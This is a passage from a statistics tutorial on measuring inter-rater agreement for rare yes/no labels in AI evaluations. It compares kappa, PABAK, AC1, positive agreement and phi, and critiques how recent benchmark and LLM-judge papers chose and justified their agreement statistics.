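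Neither set of simulations covers the data that AI evaluators often have. Zapf and colleagues used at least 50 items and gave no category a probability below 10%, while Gwet's five categories were equally common. Their results are good reasons to avoid the 1979 formula and Krippendorff's bootstrap, but they don't show that a better interval will contain the true value 95% of the time on 40 transcripts with two yeses, since no resampling method can produce kinds of yes that the sample lacks.

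### How many items kappa needs

Evaluators who need a sample size for kappa often turn to Sim and Wright's *The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005), which has a table of sample sizes for two raters and a yes/no question. The paper, a guide for physical therapists, also discusses how prevalence, rater bias and non-independent ratings affect kappa. Donner and Rotondi's *Sample Size Requirements for Interval Estimation of the Kappa Statistic* (2010) covers studies with several raters. It shows how to choose the number of items so that the lower end of kappa's confidence interval can be expected to reach a given value.

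Bujang and Baharum (2017) provide larger tables in *Guidelines of the minimum sample size requirements for Cohen's Kappa*. They calculate that two raters whose answers divide evenly between yes and no need 133 items for an 80% chance of distinguishing a kappa of 0.7 from one of 0.5, and 79 items for the same chance of distinguishing 0.9 from 0.7. They recommend doubling the number of items if the split is uneven.

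Doubling isn't enough when yeses are rare. If two raters have the same yes rate p, a standard large-sample formula for the variance of kappa is

(1 − kappa)/N × [(1 − kappa)(1 − 2 × kappa) + kappa(2 − kappa)/(2p(1 − p))]

This gives the same 133 items for an even split and about 700 for a yes rate of 5%. Bujang and Baharum's own tables include a larger increase, from 272 to 2,547 items, for a question with seven categories where one category gets 94% of the answers.

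When p is small, the second term in the brackets dominates, and the variance is roughly kappa(1 − kappa)(2 − kappa) divided by 2pN, where 2pN is the total number of yeses from both raters. Estimating a kappa of 0.6 to within 0.1 takes about 135 yeses between the two raters. At a yes rate of 5%, each rater must read about 1,350 transcripts.

These numbers are only as accurate as the evaluator's guess about the ratings. Cesana and Antonelli (2026), in *Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for the Precision and the Testing*, point out that kappa's variance depends on the full table of answers, which nobody has at the planning stage, and that existing methods give different sample sizes. They criticise Bujang and Baharum because some of the published figures can't be reproduced and many are for tests against a kappa of zero, which they consider uninteresting. But for yes/no questions, their own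 methods agree with Bujang and Baharum's method.

### Thirty-six cells and no kappa

Because of these difficulties, some researchers don't calculate an agreement statistic. Bokhari, Qassem and Javaid (2026), in *Dementia service readiness in Pakistan*, assessed six provinces and territories on six criteria, such as whether a mental health authority was active and whether memory clinics existed. Two of them independently rated each of the 36 combinations at one of three levels, compared their ratings cell by cell, and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate agreement before the discussion. They argue that a kappa would be "more likely to mislead than to inform", because 36 cells are too few for a stable kappa (they cite Sim and Wright) and unequal use of the categories could make it low even if agreement was high.

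The point about sample size is sound, since even for a yes/no question with evenly divided answers, a kappa of 0.6 on 36 items has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.26. The point about unequal categories is weaker. Bokhari and colleagues expected most ratings of specialised care in the less developed jurisdictions to fall into the lower two levels, but their final classification splits the six jurisdictions evenly into three tiers.

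Neither point explains why they left out raw agreement. The two raters had already compared all 36 answers, so they could have reported how many matched and named the cells that didn't. Sampling error is also less of a concern here than in most studies, because the six jurisdictions are the whole subject of the assessment, not a sample from a larger group. The number of matches would have shown exactly how often these two raters agreed on these cells, though not whether another pair would have agreed as often. Readers can't work out that number from the agreed classification, because two raters who differed on three cells and two who differed on twenty would both have ended with a complete consensus.

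## Other statistics proposed for skewed yes/no data

Several statisticians have proposed replacements for kappa that stay high when raters agree on nearly everything. Others report agreement on yeses and agreement on noes separately.

### Kappa with the skew taken out

Fleiss' kappa is 1 − d/[2p(1 − p)], where d is the share of rater pairs that disagree and p is the yes rate. It falls on skewed data because 2p(1 − p) shrinks. The simplest remedy is to set p to one half, whatever the raters answered. The denominator is then always 1/2, which gives

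adjusted kappa = 1 − 2d = 2A − 1

where A is the observed agreement. For the twenty transcripts, this is 2 × 0.933 − 1 = 0.867.

Researchers have arrived at this number in several ways, so it has several names. It is the same as Bennett's S and the G index that Holley and Guilford published in 1964. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin called it the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. The Brennan-Prediger coefficient sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, so it gives the same number for yes/no questions.

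PABAK equals the kappa the raters would have had on balanced data only if they would have disagreed just as often. The PABAK for the dogs' left eyes is 0.77, the same as the kappa that Kowalska and colleagues got by rebalancing the data without changing the number of disagreements. But raters may disagree more when there are more yeses to find. For example, raters who correctly say yes to half of the true yeses and no to 98% of the true noes have a PABAK of 0.88 when 5% of the items are true yeses, but a kappa of only 0.30 when half are.

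PABAK adds no information to raw agreement. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, say this is why researchers rarely use it, since raw agreement is easier to interpret.

Silveira and Siqueira (2022), in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, nevertheless conclude that G is the best agreement statistic for two raters and a yes/no question. They generated all 1,028,789 possible tables of answers for one to 68 items and correlated other statistics with G. The median correlation was 0.99 for Gwet's AC1, 0.96 for Scott's pi and 0.87 for Cohen's kappa. They had chosen G as the benchmark because its results conflicted least with those of the other statistics. But G is raw agreement on a different scale, so the correlations only show how closely each statistic follows raw agreement. The study also counted every possible table once, however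 unlikely real raters are to produce it.

### Gwet's AC1

AC1, which came second to percent agreement in the bar-length experiment, corrects for guessing, but by less when the data are skewed. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) argues that kappa treats every answer as a possible guess, although raters guess on only some items. In his model, raters answer correctly when they are certain and otherwise guess yes or no with equal probability. He estimates chance agreement in two steps.

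1. If at least one of two raters tosses a coin, their answers match half of the time.
2. Nobody knows how often at least one rater guesses, so Gwet approximates this share by 4p(1 − p), which is the variance of the yes/no answers divided by the largest variance they could have.

Multiplying the two gives

chance agreement = 1/2 × 4p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)

The approximation relies on coin tosses producing about as many yeses as noes. Raters who say yes half of the time when a behaviour is rare are probably guessing, and Gwet infers that raters who nearly always say no guessed little. For the twenty transcripts, 4p(1 − p) is 0.306, so chance agreement is 0.153 and AC1 is (0.933 − 0.153)/(1 − 0.153) = 0.921.

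The formula can also be written as

AC1 = 1 − d / [1 − 2p(1 − p)]

The denominators of AC1 and Fleiss' kappa add up to 1, so at a fixed level of agreement AC1 rises with skew while kappa falls. In Shankar and Bangdiwala's two examples with 85% agreement, AC1 rises from 0.70 for the balanced answers to 0.81 for the skewed ones, while kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.32.

AC1 always lies between 2A − 1 and A because its denominator lies between 1/2 and 1. When yeses are rare, AC1 nearly equals raw agreement. In *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for video models, one set of labels has 95% agreement and an AC1 of 0.947.

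Vach and Gerke object that 2p(1 − p), which AC1 uses as expected agreement, is actually the probability that two unrelated raters with yes rate p would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. An AC1 of zero also does not generally indicate chance-level agreement, although *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) interprets it that way. For example, two raters who each say yes to a random 5% of items have a long-run AC1 of 0.90. In one of Vach and Gerke's examples, two raters each say no to 10% of the items but never to the same one. They agree as rarely as their yes rates allow, yet AC1 is 0.76.

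AC1 can be higher for raters who miss more true cases. When 5% of items are true yeses, a pair of raters who each correctly say no to 98% of true noes has an AC1 of 0.952 if each catches 95% of true yeses, and 0.956 if each catches only 5%. Both pairs agree equally often, but the second pair says yes less often, which lowers AC1's estimate of chance agreement and so raises AC1. If neither rater ever says yes, AC1 is 1.

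AC1 subtracts less for guessing when answers are skewed, on the assumption that skewed answers involve little guessing. That assumption holds only if guesses are equally likely to be yes or no. If unsure raters of AI transcripts default to no, their guesses make the answers more skewed, so AC1 subtracts less for guessing when it should subtract more. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* also notes that AC1's chance agreement can never exceed one half, even if some raters answer at random.

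Gwet tested AC1 in a simulation in which 95% of items belonged to one category. Two raters judged 20, 60, 80 or 100 items, with 500 samples for each setting. When each rater guessed on 5% of the items, the average AC1 was within 1% of the true value, while PABAK was 4% to 5% too low and Cohen's kappa was 32% to 39% too low. With 20 items, the standard deviation across samples was about 0.06 for AC1, 0.09 for PABAK and 0.39 for kappa.

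Vach and Gerke reply that Gwet took the "true" value from the model he had used to derive AC1, so it is no surprise that AC1 came closest. The model also makes AC1 unnecessary. In it, raters disagree only when at least one of them guesses, and half of those items produce a disagreement. The share of items with a guess must therefore be 2d, and the share with a lucky match must be d. The true value is then

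(A − d) / (1 − d) = (2A − 1) / A

which depends on raw agreement alone. Applied to the twenty transcripts, it gives 0.929. The model implies that a typical pair had a guess on about three transcripts, whereas AC1's approximation implies about six. So even an evaluator who accepts Gwet's account of guessing has no reason to estimate it from the yes rate.

AC1 varies less than kappa on small samples. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao, who found this for yes/no questions with several raters. They recommended AC1 when small, skewed samples make kappa unstable. But AC1 is stable because it stays close to raw agreement, which is also stable.

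Readers may also misjudge how good an AC1 value is. Many researchers describe kappa values with Landis and Koch's scale, on which values above 0.6 are "substantial" and values above 0.8 are "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke say nobody should apply these labels to AC1, because it is usually higher than kappa, often much higher. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning.

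### Positive and negative agreement

Cicchetti and Feinstein's own remedy for the paradoxes was to report two numbers, positive agreement and negative agreement. Positive agreement is the probability that another rater said yes to an item, given that one rater did. Negative agreement is the same probability for noes. *The interobserver agreement of ECG abnormalities using Minnesota codes* uses this definition to compare three raters' readings of heart recordings.

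If r of the R raters said yes to an item, then

positive agreement = sum of r(r − 1) / [(R − 1) × sum of r]

where both sums run over all items. In the twenty transcripts, each of the three yeses on the unanimous transcript matches two other answers, and the two isolated yeses match none. That makes six matches out of a possible ten, or 0.60. The same calculation for noes gives 106/110, or 0.96.

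Raw agreement is a weighted average of the two:

A = p × positive agreement + (1 − p) × negative agreement

Positive agreement has a weight of only 8.3% here, so it can change a lot without much effect on the average. If raters A and B again change their answers on the unanimous transcript to no, leaving only C's yes, raw agreement falls only to 0.900 and negative agreement to 0.95. Positive agreement falls to zero, because no two raters now answer yes on the same transcript.

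Positive agreement is closely related to kappa. If the raters answered independently, all with yes rate p, another rater would also say yes with probability p. Correcting positive agreement for this gives Fleiss' kappa exactly:

kappa = (positive agreement − p) / (1 − p)

For the twenty transcripts, kappa is (0.600 − 0.083)/(1 − 0.083) = 0.564. When yeses are rare, the correction is small and kappa is close to positive agreement. A low kappa on such data therefore means that the raters seldom say yes to the same items. Positive agreement is easier to understand because it is a probability, and its value doesn't depend on how many items everyone marked no.

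Positive agreement is no more stable than kappa, though. The 0.60 is calculated from only five yeses, three of them about the same transcript, and its bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 1. If nobody says yes, positive agreement is undefined. Vanbelle and colleagues use an example of similar size with many more yeses, in which five obstetricians classify twenty recordings of fetal heart rates as normal or abnormal. Forty of the 100 answers are "abnormal". Positive agreement is 0.66, but the 95% interval still runs from 0.47 to 0.86.

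With several raters, positive agreement also depends on how the evaluator averages across pairs. The formula above pools the answers of all pairs and gives 0.66 for the obstetricians. Calculating positive agreement for each pair and taking the mean gives 0.69. Both methods give 0.83 if the evaluator leaves out one obstetrician, who called 60% of the recordings abnormal while the others called 30% to 45% abnormal. Vanbelle and colleagues say that researchers generally prefer the pooled version, partly because it has a formula for confidence intervals.

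For two raters, positive agreement is the same as the F1 score, which machine-learning researchers use to compare a classifier's labels with the truth. The Jaccard coefficient is a related but stricter measure, equal to the number of items both raters marked yes divided by the number at least one of them marked yes. A positive agreement of 0.60 corresponds to a Jaccard coefficient of 0.43. The obstetric example comes from a 1991 article by Grant, who called the Jaccard coefficient "the proportion of agreement", a name most researchers use for raw agreement.

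### The phi coefficient

The formula for phi, the correlation between two raters' yes/no answers, is

phi = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(Y₁N₁Y₂N₂)

Here n₁₁ is the number of items both raters marked yes, n₀₀ is the number both marked no, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ are the numbers of each kind of disagreement. For each rater, Y is the number of yeses and N is the number of noes.

Phi does not correct for skew, since it equals Cohen's kappa when two raters have the same yes rate. When C's yes is left on its own, every rater has one yes and the mean phi falls from 0.607 to −0.05.

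Phi is undefined if either rater gives the same answer to every item, because its denominator is then zero. In one of Silveira and Siqueira's examples, one rater says yes to all 200 items and the other says yes to 190. They agree on 95% of the items and Cohen's kappa is zero, but phi is undefined. In a panel of three, if one rater never says yes, phi is undefined for two of the three pairs.

### Twelve geometry problems and fourteen scales

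The choice of coefficient can decide whether a set of ratings looks reliable. *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?* (Quarfoot and Levine, 2016) describes a project in which eight experts worked through twelve high-school geometry problems and rated each one on 14 nine-point scales. Agreement on the Authenticity scale ranged from 0.11 to 0.74, depending on the coefficient. Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and a version of Cohen's kappa for several raters gave the low values, while the Brennan-Prediger coefficient and AC2, Gwet's extension of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses, gave the high ones.

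The coefficients gave similar results on Difficulty and Novelty, where the ratings were spread over the scale. The researchers had chosen the problems to vary in difficulty without considering the other 13 traits, and most Authenticity ratings fell in a small part of the scale. With so few problems, the standard errors were often around 0.2.

Quarfoot and Levine then simulated eight raters scoring 100 items. The first rater's scores came from one of six distributions, some of them heavily skewed. The other raters' scores were scattered around the first rater's in one of six patterns, ranging from close agreement to random scores. They ran each combination 500 times. On a nine-point scale, changing only the distribution moved Fleiss' kappa by 0.35 to 0.65 in the five non-random patterns. AC2 moved by only 0.05 to 0.13.

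Quarfoot and Levine call a coefficient robust if it gives roughly the same result for a fixed level of agreement, whatever the distribution of scores. AC2 and Brennan-Prediger did well by that definition, and the researchers conclude that the kappas and alpha are difficult to trust. They also found that the kappas and alpha were more consistently close to zero when the other raters' scores were random.

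Their definition favours what de Vet and colleagues call an absolute measure, one that depends on the raters' errors but not on how much the items vary. But raters can get a high score on such a measure just by using a small part of the scale. With squared differences as the penalty, as in this study, Brennan-Prediger compares the raters with people who pick at random, evenly, from all nine points. The average squared difference between two such people is 13.33. For raters who pick at random from three neighbouring points, it is 1.33, so they score 1 − 1.33/13.33 = 0.90 without looking at the problems. The simulation could not show this because its random raters drew evenly from the whole scale.

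The simulated scales had four to eleven points, so the sizes of these effects don't carry over to yes/no questions. But raters who nearly always say no also use a small part of their scale. The table compares the statistics on the twenty transcripts, on the changed version in which C's yes is left on its own, and for two pairs of useless raters. The last column gives long-run values.

| Statistic | Twenty transcripts | C's yes on its own | Both always say no | Both say yes to a random 5% |
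|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise agreement | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| PABAK | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| AC1 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Negative agreement | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Positive agreement | 0.60 | 0.00 | undefined | 0.05 |
| Mean phi | 0.61 | −0.05 | undefined | 0.00 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.56 | −0.05 | undefined | 0.00 |

Like raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 are high for raters who never read the transcripts, and they barely change when the only shared yes disappears. This problem is more serious for PABAK and AC1 because a reader who sees a "chance-corrected" 0.90 will probably assume that the correction has ruled out raters who answer at random.

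## How published AI evaluations chose and defended a statistic

Rao and Callison-Burch found that papers on LLM judges seldom explain the choices behind their agreement figures. Some AI evaluations from 2025 and 2026 do give a reason for choosing one statistic over another, and most of these also report enough data to check that reason.

### Raw agreement as the main figure

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, used a form of average pairwise agreement. Experts compared a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. The model's version scored 1 if the expert preferred it, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half a match. Without ties, this is ordinary average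 pairwise agreement. On a public set of 220 tasks, excluding 12 that an automated grader could not handle, agreement averaged 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between the grader and the experts.

Patwardhan and colleagues say that Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are "less directly applicable" because the scores are ordered. This is a weak reason. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, a study of 21 LLM judges, point out that alpha also works for ordinal scales. Weighted kappa does too, because it gives partial credit for near misses. The GDPval measure is the observed agreement in a linearly weighted kappa, without the correction for chance agreement.

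If there were no ties and experts preferred the model half of the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and chance-corrected agreement would be 0.42 for the experts and 0.31 for the automated grader. OpenAI describes the grader as within about five points of the experts. On the same data, the grader's agreement beyond chance would be about three quarters of the experts', which sounds like a larger gap.

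Chance agreement matters more when comparing models. Patwardhan and colleagues give two reasons why agreement was highest for the weakest models: the models' work is easier to tell from a professional's, and experts prefer it less often. The second reason is an effect of skew, which would raise agreement even between experts who chose at random. We therefore can't tell from the raw figures whether experts judged the weak models more reliably.

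Google DeepMind's MKA benchmark reuses the GDPval measure for pass/fail verdicts and supplies the missing pass rates. It tests whether AI agents can do professional work that depends on reading drawings, charts and photographs. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) had three experts grade one piece of work for each of 50 tasks, criterion by criterion, and ran an LLM judge three times on the same work. The judge and the experts gave the same verdict 96.2% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. Weighted by importance, both the judge and the experts passed between 69% and 70% of the criteria. Those pass rates put chance agreement between the judge and the experts at 57.6% and Cohen's kappa at 0.91.

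The choice of statistic makes little difference here because the pass rate is near 70%. At that rate, 3.8% disagreement lowers kappa by only 0.09, compared with 0.40 at a pass rate of 5%.

The researchers partly determined the pass rate themselves. To get a balanced mix of passes and fails, they kept only the more important criteria and removed redundant passing checks from high-scoring tasks. This is a sensible way to test whether a judge recognises both, but the kappa describes the trimmed sample, not the full benchmark, which also contains 6,396 routine criteria on which all four tested models scored above 95%.

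Singh and colleagues also report the judge's errors against the experts' majority verdict. The judge passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts failed and failed 2.1% of those they passed. These two error rates are more useful than agreement or kappa to someone who wants to use the judge on other data, because agreement and kappa both depend on the pass rate. The researchers could estimate both error rates because the experts had failed about a third of the criteria.

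### Low kappas blamed on skew

Other evaluators report a low kappa alongside high raw agreement and attribute the difference to skew. Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, which evaluates "Frankentexts", stories that a language model assembles mostly from passages of human-written books. Three annotators read 30 stories and judged whether each was relevant to its prompt, whether it was coherent, and whether a human or an AI had written it. The researchers report raw agreement of 0.67 to 0.97 and explain the low Fleiss' kappas by the paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti described.

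Their published raw agreement values fit the average share of annotators who gave the majority answer, which can't fall below 0.67 with three annotators. They define the measure as how often two of the three annotators agree, but on a yes/no question at least two always do. Doubling their figure and subtracting 1 gives average pairwise agreement, because a unanimous story scores 1 on both measures and a split story scores 2/3 on theirs and 1/3 on pairwise agreement.

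| Question | Share giving the majority answer | Average pairwise agreement | Share of answers in the rarer category | Fleiss' kappa | Kappa if the answers were evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the prompt | 0.92 | 0.84 | 9% | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Coherent | 0.83 | 0.67 | 29% | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Human or AI author | 0.74 | 0.49 | 39% | −0.08 | −0.02 |

The last column keeps the number of disagreements and changes only the skew. (The researchers print 8% for the rarer answer on relevance, but their kappa fits eight noes among the 90 answers, which is 9%.)

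Skew explains the low kappa for relevance, which would be 0.69 without the skew, but only part of the low kappa for coherence. It explains almost nothing about the authorship question, where the annotators agreed 49% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected from coin tosses. A reader who accepted skew as the general explanation would miss that the annotators could not agree on who wrote the stories.

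Even for relevance, the explanation does not make the labels informative. The eight noes fell on seven stories, so one story got two noes and none got three. The human answers were meant to validate an LLM judge, GPT-4.1, which called all 30 stories relevant and matched the human majority on 29 of them, or 97%. It missed the only story that most annotators had called irrelevant, so the 97% is no evidence that the judge can recognise an irrelevant story.

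In *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), the rare answer is "pass". The program rewrites prompts until a deliberately weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, gives a wrong answer, and three larger models judge whether each reply fails. Pairs of judges agreed 80% to 87% of the time, but their Cohen's kappas were −0.05, −0.05 and −0.11. Khandelwal attributes the low kappas to the fact that 90% to 97% of the verdicts were fails, and recommends reporting kappa together with how often the judges split on each type of task.

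The three judges passed one, three and three replies. The published agreement and kappas fit these counts only if no two judges ever passed the same reply. They also fit 30 prompts, the size of the pilot, not the 45 that Khandelwal gives for the full study. With 45 prompts, the pairs that disagreed on four prompts would have agreed 91% of the time instead of 87%. The number of prompts also affects the recommended figures, because the five instruction-following prompts on which the judges split are 33% of fifteen but 50% of the pilot's ten.

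Skew only partly explains the negative kappas. The program stopped working on a prompt once the judges, or a fourth model that settled split votes, had confirmed a failure, and the agreement figures cover only these confirmed failures. This excluded every reply that all three judges passed, and those are the clearest cases of agreement on a pass. At the reported average number of attempts, 30 prompts would have produced about sixteen earlier replies without a confirmed failure. If all three judges passed those sixteen, including them would raise the lowest kappa from −0.11 to 0.73. Data from confirmed failures alone can't show whether the judges were good at recognising a pass.

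*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, has 1,440 replies with balanced labels for safety and skewed labels for the variety of Arabic used. The annotators agreed on 85.8% of the safety labels, and Cohen's kappa, PABAK and AC1 were almost identical, at 0.714, 0.717 and 0.721. They agreed on 98.1% of the language-variety labels, but kappa was only 0.42. The researchers attribute the low kappa to skew, because nearly every reply was in Modern Standard Arabic.

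That is correct, but the lower kappa is still informative. If we reduce the labels to standard Arabic or not, 0.42 is consistent with roughly ten replies that both annotators labelled as another variety, compared with 27 on which they disagreed. The labels are good enough to show that the models nearly always reply in standard Arabic, but they don't reliably identify the replies in other varieties.

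### Kappa left out or moved to an appendix

Some researchers go further and replace kappa. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) introduced TraceJudgeBench, which tests whether LLM judges favour answers that merely look well cited, and whether telling judges to ignore citations stops them from noticing real differences in quality. Two annotators checked samples of the answer pairs. The researchers reported raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 "instead of Cohen's kappa", which they say is known to collapse on skewed data.

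They deliberately skewed each set so that nearly all its pairs would have the same correct label.

| Set | Pairs checked | Raw agreement | PABAK | AC1 | Label both annotators gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar answers with different citations | 200 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.92 | "equivalent" for 183 |
| Slight difference in quality | 100 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.96 | "plain answer better" for 1 |
| Moderate difference in quality | 100 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | "plain answer better" for 91 |

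In the first set, the annotators agreed on 184 pairs and disagreed on 16. They called 183 of those 184 pairs equivalent. If their only options were "equivalent" and "not equivalent", kappa would be between 0.07 and 0.10. When one annotator thought a pair was not equivalent, the other agreed only 11% of the time.

A reader who sees only the 0.84 and 0.92 would not learn this. The omission does little harm to the researchers' argument, which depends on most of the pairs being equivalent, because both annotators judged 183 of the 200 pairs they checked to be equivalent. But the benchmark has 1,000 pairs of this kind, and anyone who planned to have the annotators find and remove the exceptions among the other 800 would need to know how rarely they agreed on one.

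Zhao, Wang and Chen's main claim depends on the third set. They found that strict instructions made judges declare ties between answers that differed in quality, and they needed human labels to establish the difference. The annotators agreed on every pair in this set and labelled nine of them differently from the rest, so kappa would also have been 1. The objection to kappa doesn't apply here, and reporting kappa would have strengthened their case.

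*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports kappa only in an appendix. Two annotators rated how well a language model had summarised 28 legal issues, and nearly all their ratings were 4 or 5. The researchers prefer AC2, the version of AC1 that gives credit for near misses, arguing that kappa on such data measures "the rarity of disagreement rather than its substance". But AC2 doesn't measure the substance either, since two raters who each toss a coin to choose between 4 and 5 would have a long-run AC2 of 0.94 on a five-point scale with squared differences as the penalty.

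Reporting an undefined kappa as zero can make the statistic look worse than it is. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored models that analyse satellite and map data. They agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, yet the researchers report a kappa of 0.00 for both and conclude that AC1 correctly reflects the agreement. Kappa can be zero for the first attribute, but for the second, where the raters agreed on every model, it must be 1 or undefined. Someone, or some software, seems to have entered the undefined value as zero. The same substitution appears in the records for the Gemini sycophancy audit.

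None of these researchers rejects kappa mainly because the sample is small, and neither does OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Vishnubhotla and colleagues likewise cite the skew in their six judges' answers as their reason for reporting raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems while they are running, comes closest to arguing for raw agreement on small, skewed data, although its items are not AI outputs. Two raters scored seven items for feasibility on a four-point scale, and one rater put five of them in the same category.

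Kappa for these ratings is 0.53 unweighted, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. Changing one rating moves the quadratic figure by about 0.13. The study reports 0.74 as its main result because the instructions to raters specified quadratic weights before anyone compared the ratings. Otherwise, a reader might suspect that the highest of the three kappas had been chosen afterwards. The study also reports that the raters agreed exactly on five items and were one step apart on two, and calls this "the more transparent summary at this sample size".

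That reason is sound, since a reader can picture seven items but can't easily judge what a kappa of 0.74 on them means. But a figure that is easy to understand can still be imprecise. If the seven items were a random sample from a larger group, an exact 95% interval for the rate of exact agreement would run from 29% to 96%.

### The gap as a measure of overstatement

Norman and colleagues, by contrast, recommend making a chance-corrected statistic the headline figure. They compared the 21 LLM judges with the reference labels of three benchmarks and found that raw agreement was always higher than Cohen's kappa. They call the gap "kappa deflation" and treat it as the amount by which raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to discriminate. On MT-Bench, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers or declare a tie, the gap averaged 38.6 percentage points.

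With A for observed agreement and E for chance agreement, the gap is

A − kappa = (1 − A) × E / (1 − E)

When yes and no are equally common, E is 0.5 and the gap equals the rate of disagreement. When only 5% of answers are yes, E is 0.905 and the gap is 9.5 times the rate of disagreement. The gap is therefore 38 points both for a judge that agrees with people on 62% of evenly split items and for one that agrees with them on 96% of items when only 5% are yes. The same "overstatement" can come from a poor judge or from skewed data.

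Ties probably also contribute to the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues report 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge by kappa. They describe the three labels as balanced, with chance agreement of about one third, but at that level 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. Their raw agreement probably leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, while kappa includes them. If chance agreement is one third on the full set, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to 67% raw agreement, so about half of the 34-point gap comes from leaving out the ties and the rest from the correction for chance.

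They also say that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but balanced labels lower it. The gap on RewardBench, their third benchmark, averaged only about 10 points, mainly because the judges agreed with its labels more often.

RewardBench also shows that kappa can be zero even when judges are accurate. Each item has a better and a worse answer, and the standard set-up always puts the better one first, so the correct label is "A" for every item. Kappa is always zero when only one rater's answers vary, so it was 0.000 for every judge. Norman and colleagues fixed this by randomising the order of the answers, after which the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

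Randomising the order makes the two labels about equally common, so kappa becomes roughly 2A − 1, where A is raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the reference on 95.6% of items, which gives 0.91, close to the reported 0.90. Kappa on the repaired benchmark therefore adds little to raw agreement. Evaluators can balance "A" and "B" this way because those labels only mark position, but they can't do the same when "yes" means that a model misled its user.

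Norman and colleagues rightly say that agreement can be high for bad reasons, and correcting for chance doesn't always reveal them. When they ran Qwen 3 8B repeatedly as a judge on MT-Bench, its verdicts had an alpha of 0.992 across runs. Yet it changed its verdict on 19% of the comparisons when they swapped the order of the two answers.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) also uses kappa, in a study of chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. It compares three LLM judges with a human consensus on seven criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion. The researchers expected mostly negative judgements and preferred kappa to the F1 score because they believed it "handles class imbalance in a robust manner". The kappas were 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi.

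These researchers adopted kappa because of skew, the same reason Zhao, Wang and Chen dropped it. But kappa is not robust to skew, and when yeses are rare it is close to the F1 score for the yes label. A better argument for adopting kappa is that the researchers wanted to know whether the judges recognise harmful replies, and raw agreement would have consisted mostly of matching noes.

### Labels that raters had already discussed

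The choice of statistic makes almost no difference in a Meta study of sycophancy, but the figures can't show how well the raters agreed independently. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built an LLM grader that decides whether a reply agrees with a user when it should not. Three of the researchers labelled 299 replies to check the grader. Their yes rates were 46%, 37% and 43%, so the data were fairly balanced. Pairs of raters agreed on 90.9% to 97.0% of replies, with Cohen's kappas of 0.81 to 0.94.

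The three raters first labelled the replies independently, then discussed their disagreements and could change their answers before calculating these figures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say the results do not measure independent reliability. They don't report agreement before the discussion, which could have been much lower. After it, the raters were split on 28 of the 297 replies that all three had answered yes or no, and their pooled pairwise agreement was 93.7%. If the discussion had settled another 28 disagreements, the raters would have started with 56 split replies, agreement of about 87% and a kappa of about 0.74, compared with 0.87 after the discussion. If it had settled 56, the original kappa would have been about 0.61. Neither raw agreement nor a chance-corrected statistic calculated from the final labels can show how much the raters agreed before the discussion.

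Discussion can still improve reference labels, since raters may catch each other's oversights. The grader matched the raters' majority answer on 275 of the 299 replies (92%), with a kappa of 0.84. It flagged every reply that the majority considered inappropriate agreement, but it also flagged 24 (14%) of the replies that the majority considered acceptable.

Those false alarms would matter far more if inappropriate agreement were rare. If only 5% of replies were true cases and the grader's error rates stayed the same, it would still agree with people 86% of the time, but kappa would fall to about 0.37 and nearly three quarters of the grader's yeses would be wrong. These figures can be calculated because Bhattacharjee and colleagues published the full table of the grader's answers against the majority's.

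## Choosing a statistic and justifying it in a report

An evaluator can settle most questions about agreement before the raters start work. The first two of the five steps below come before anyone sees a rating.

1. State the claim that the labels must support.
2. Choose the main statistic for that claim, and decide what to do if the raters give too few yeses.
3. Once the ratings are in, count each rater's yeses.
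4. Compute the agreement expected from the yes rate alone, 1 − 2p(1 − p), where p is the pooled yes rate.
5. Report the main statistic together with the counts from which readers can compute the others.

| What the evaluation claims | Main statistic | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Another trained rater would usually give the same label | Average pairwise agreement | Yes rate and expected agreement |
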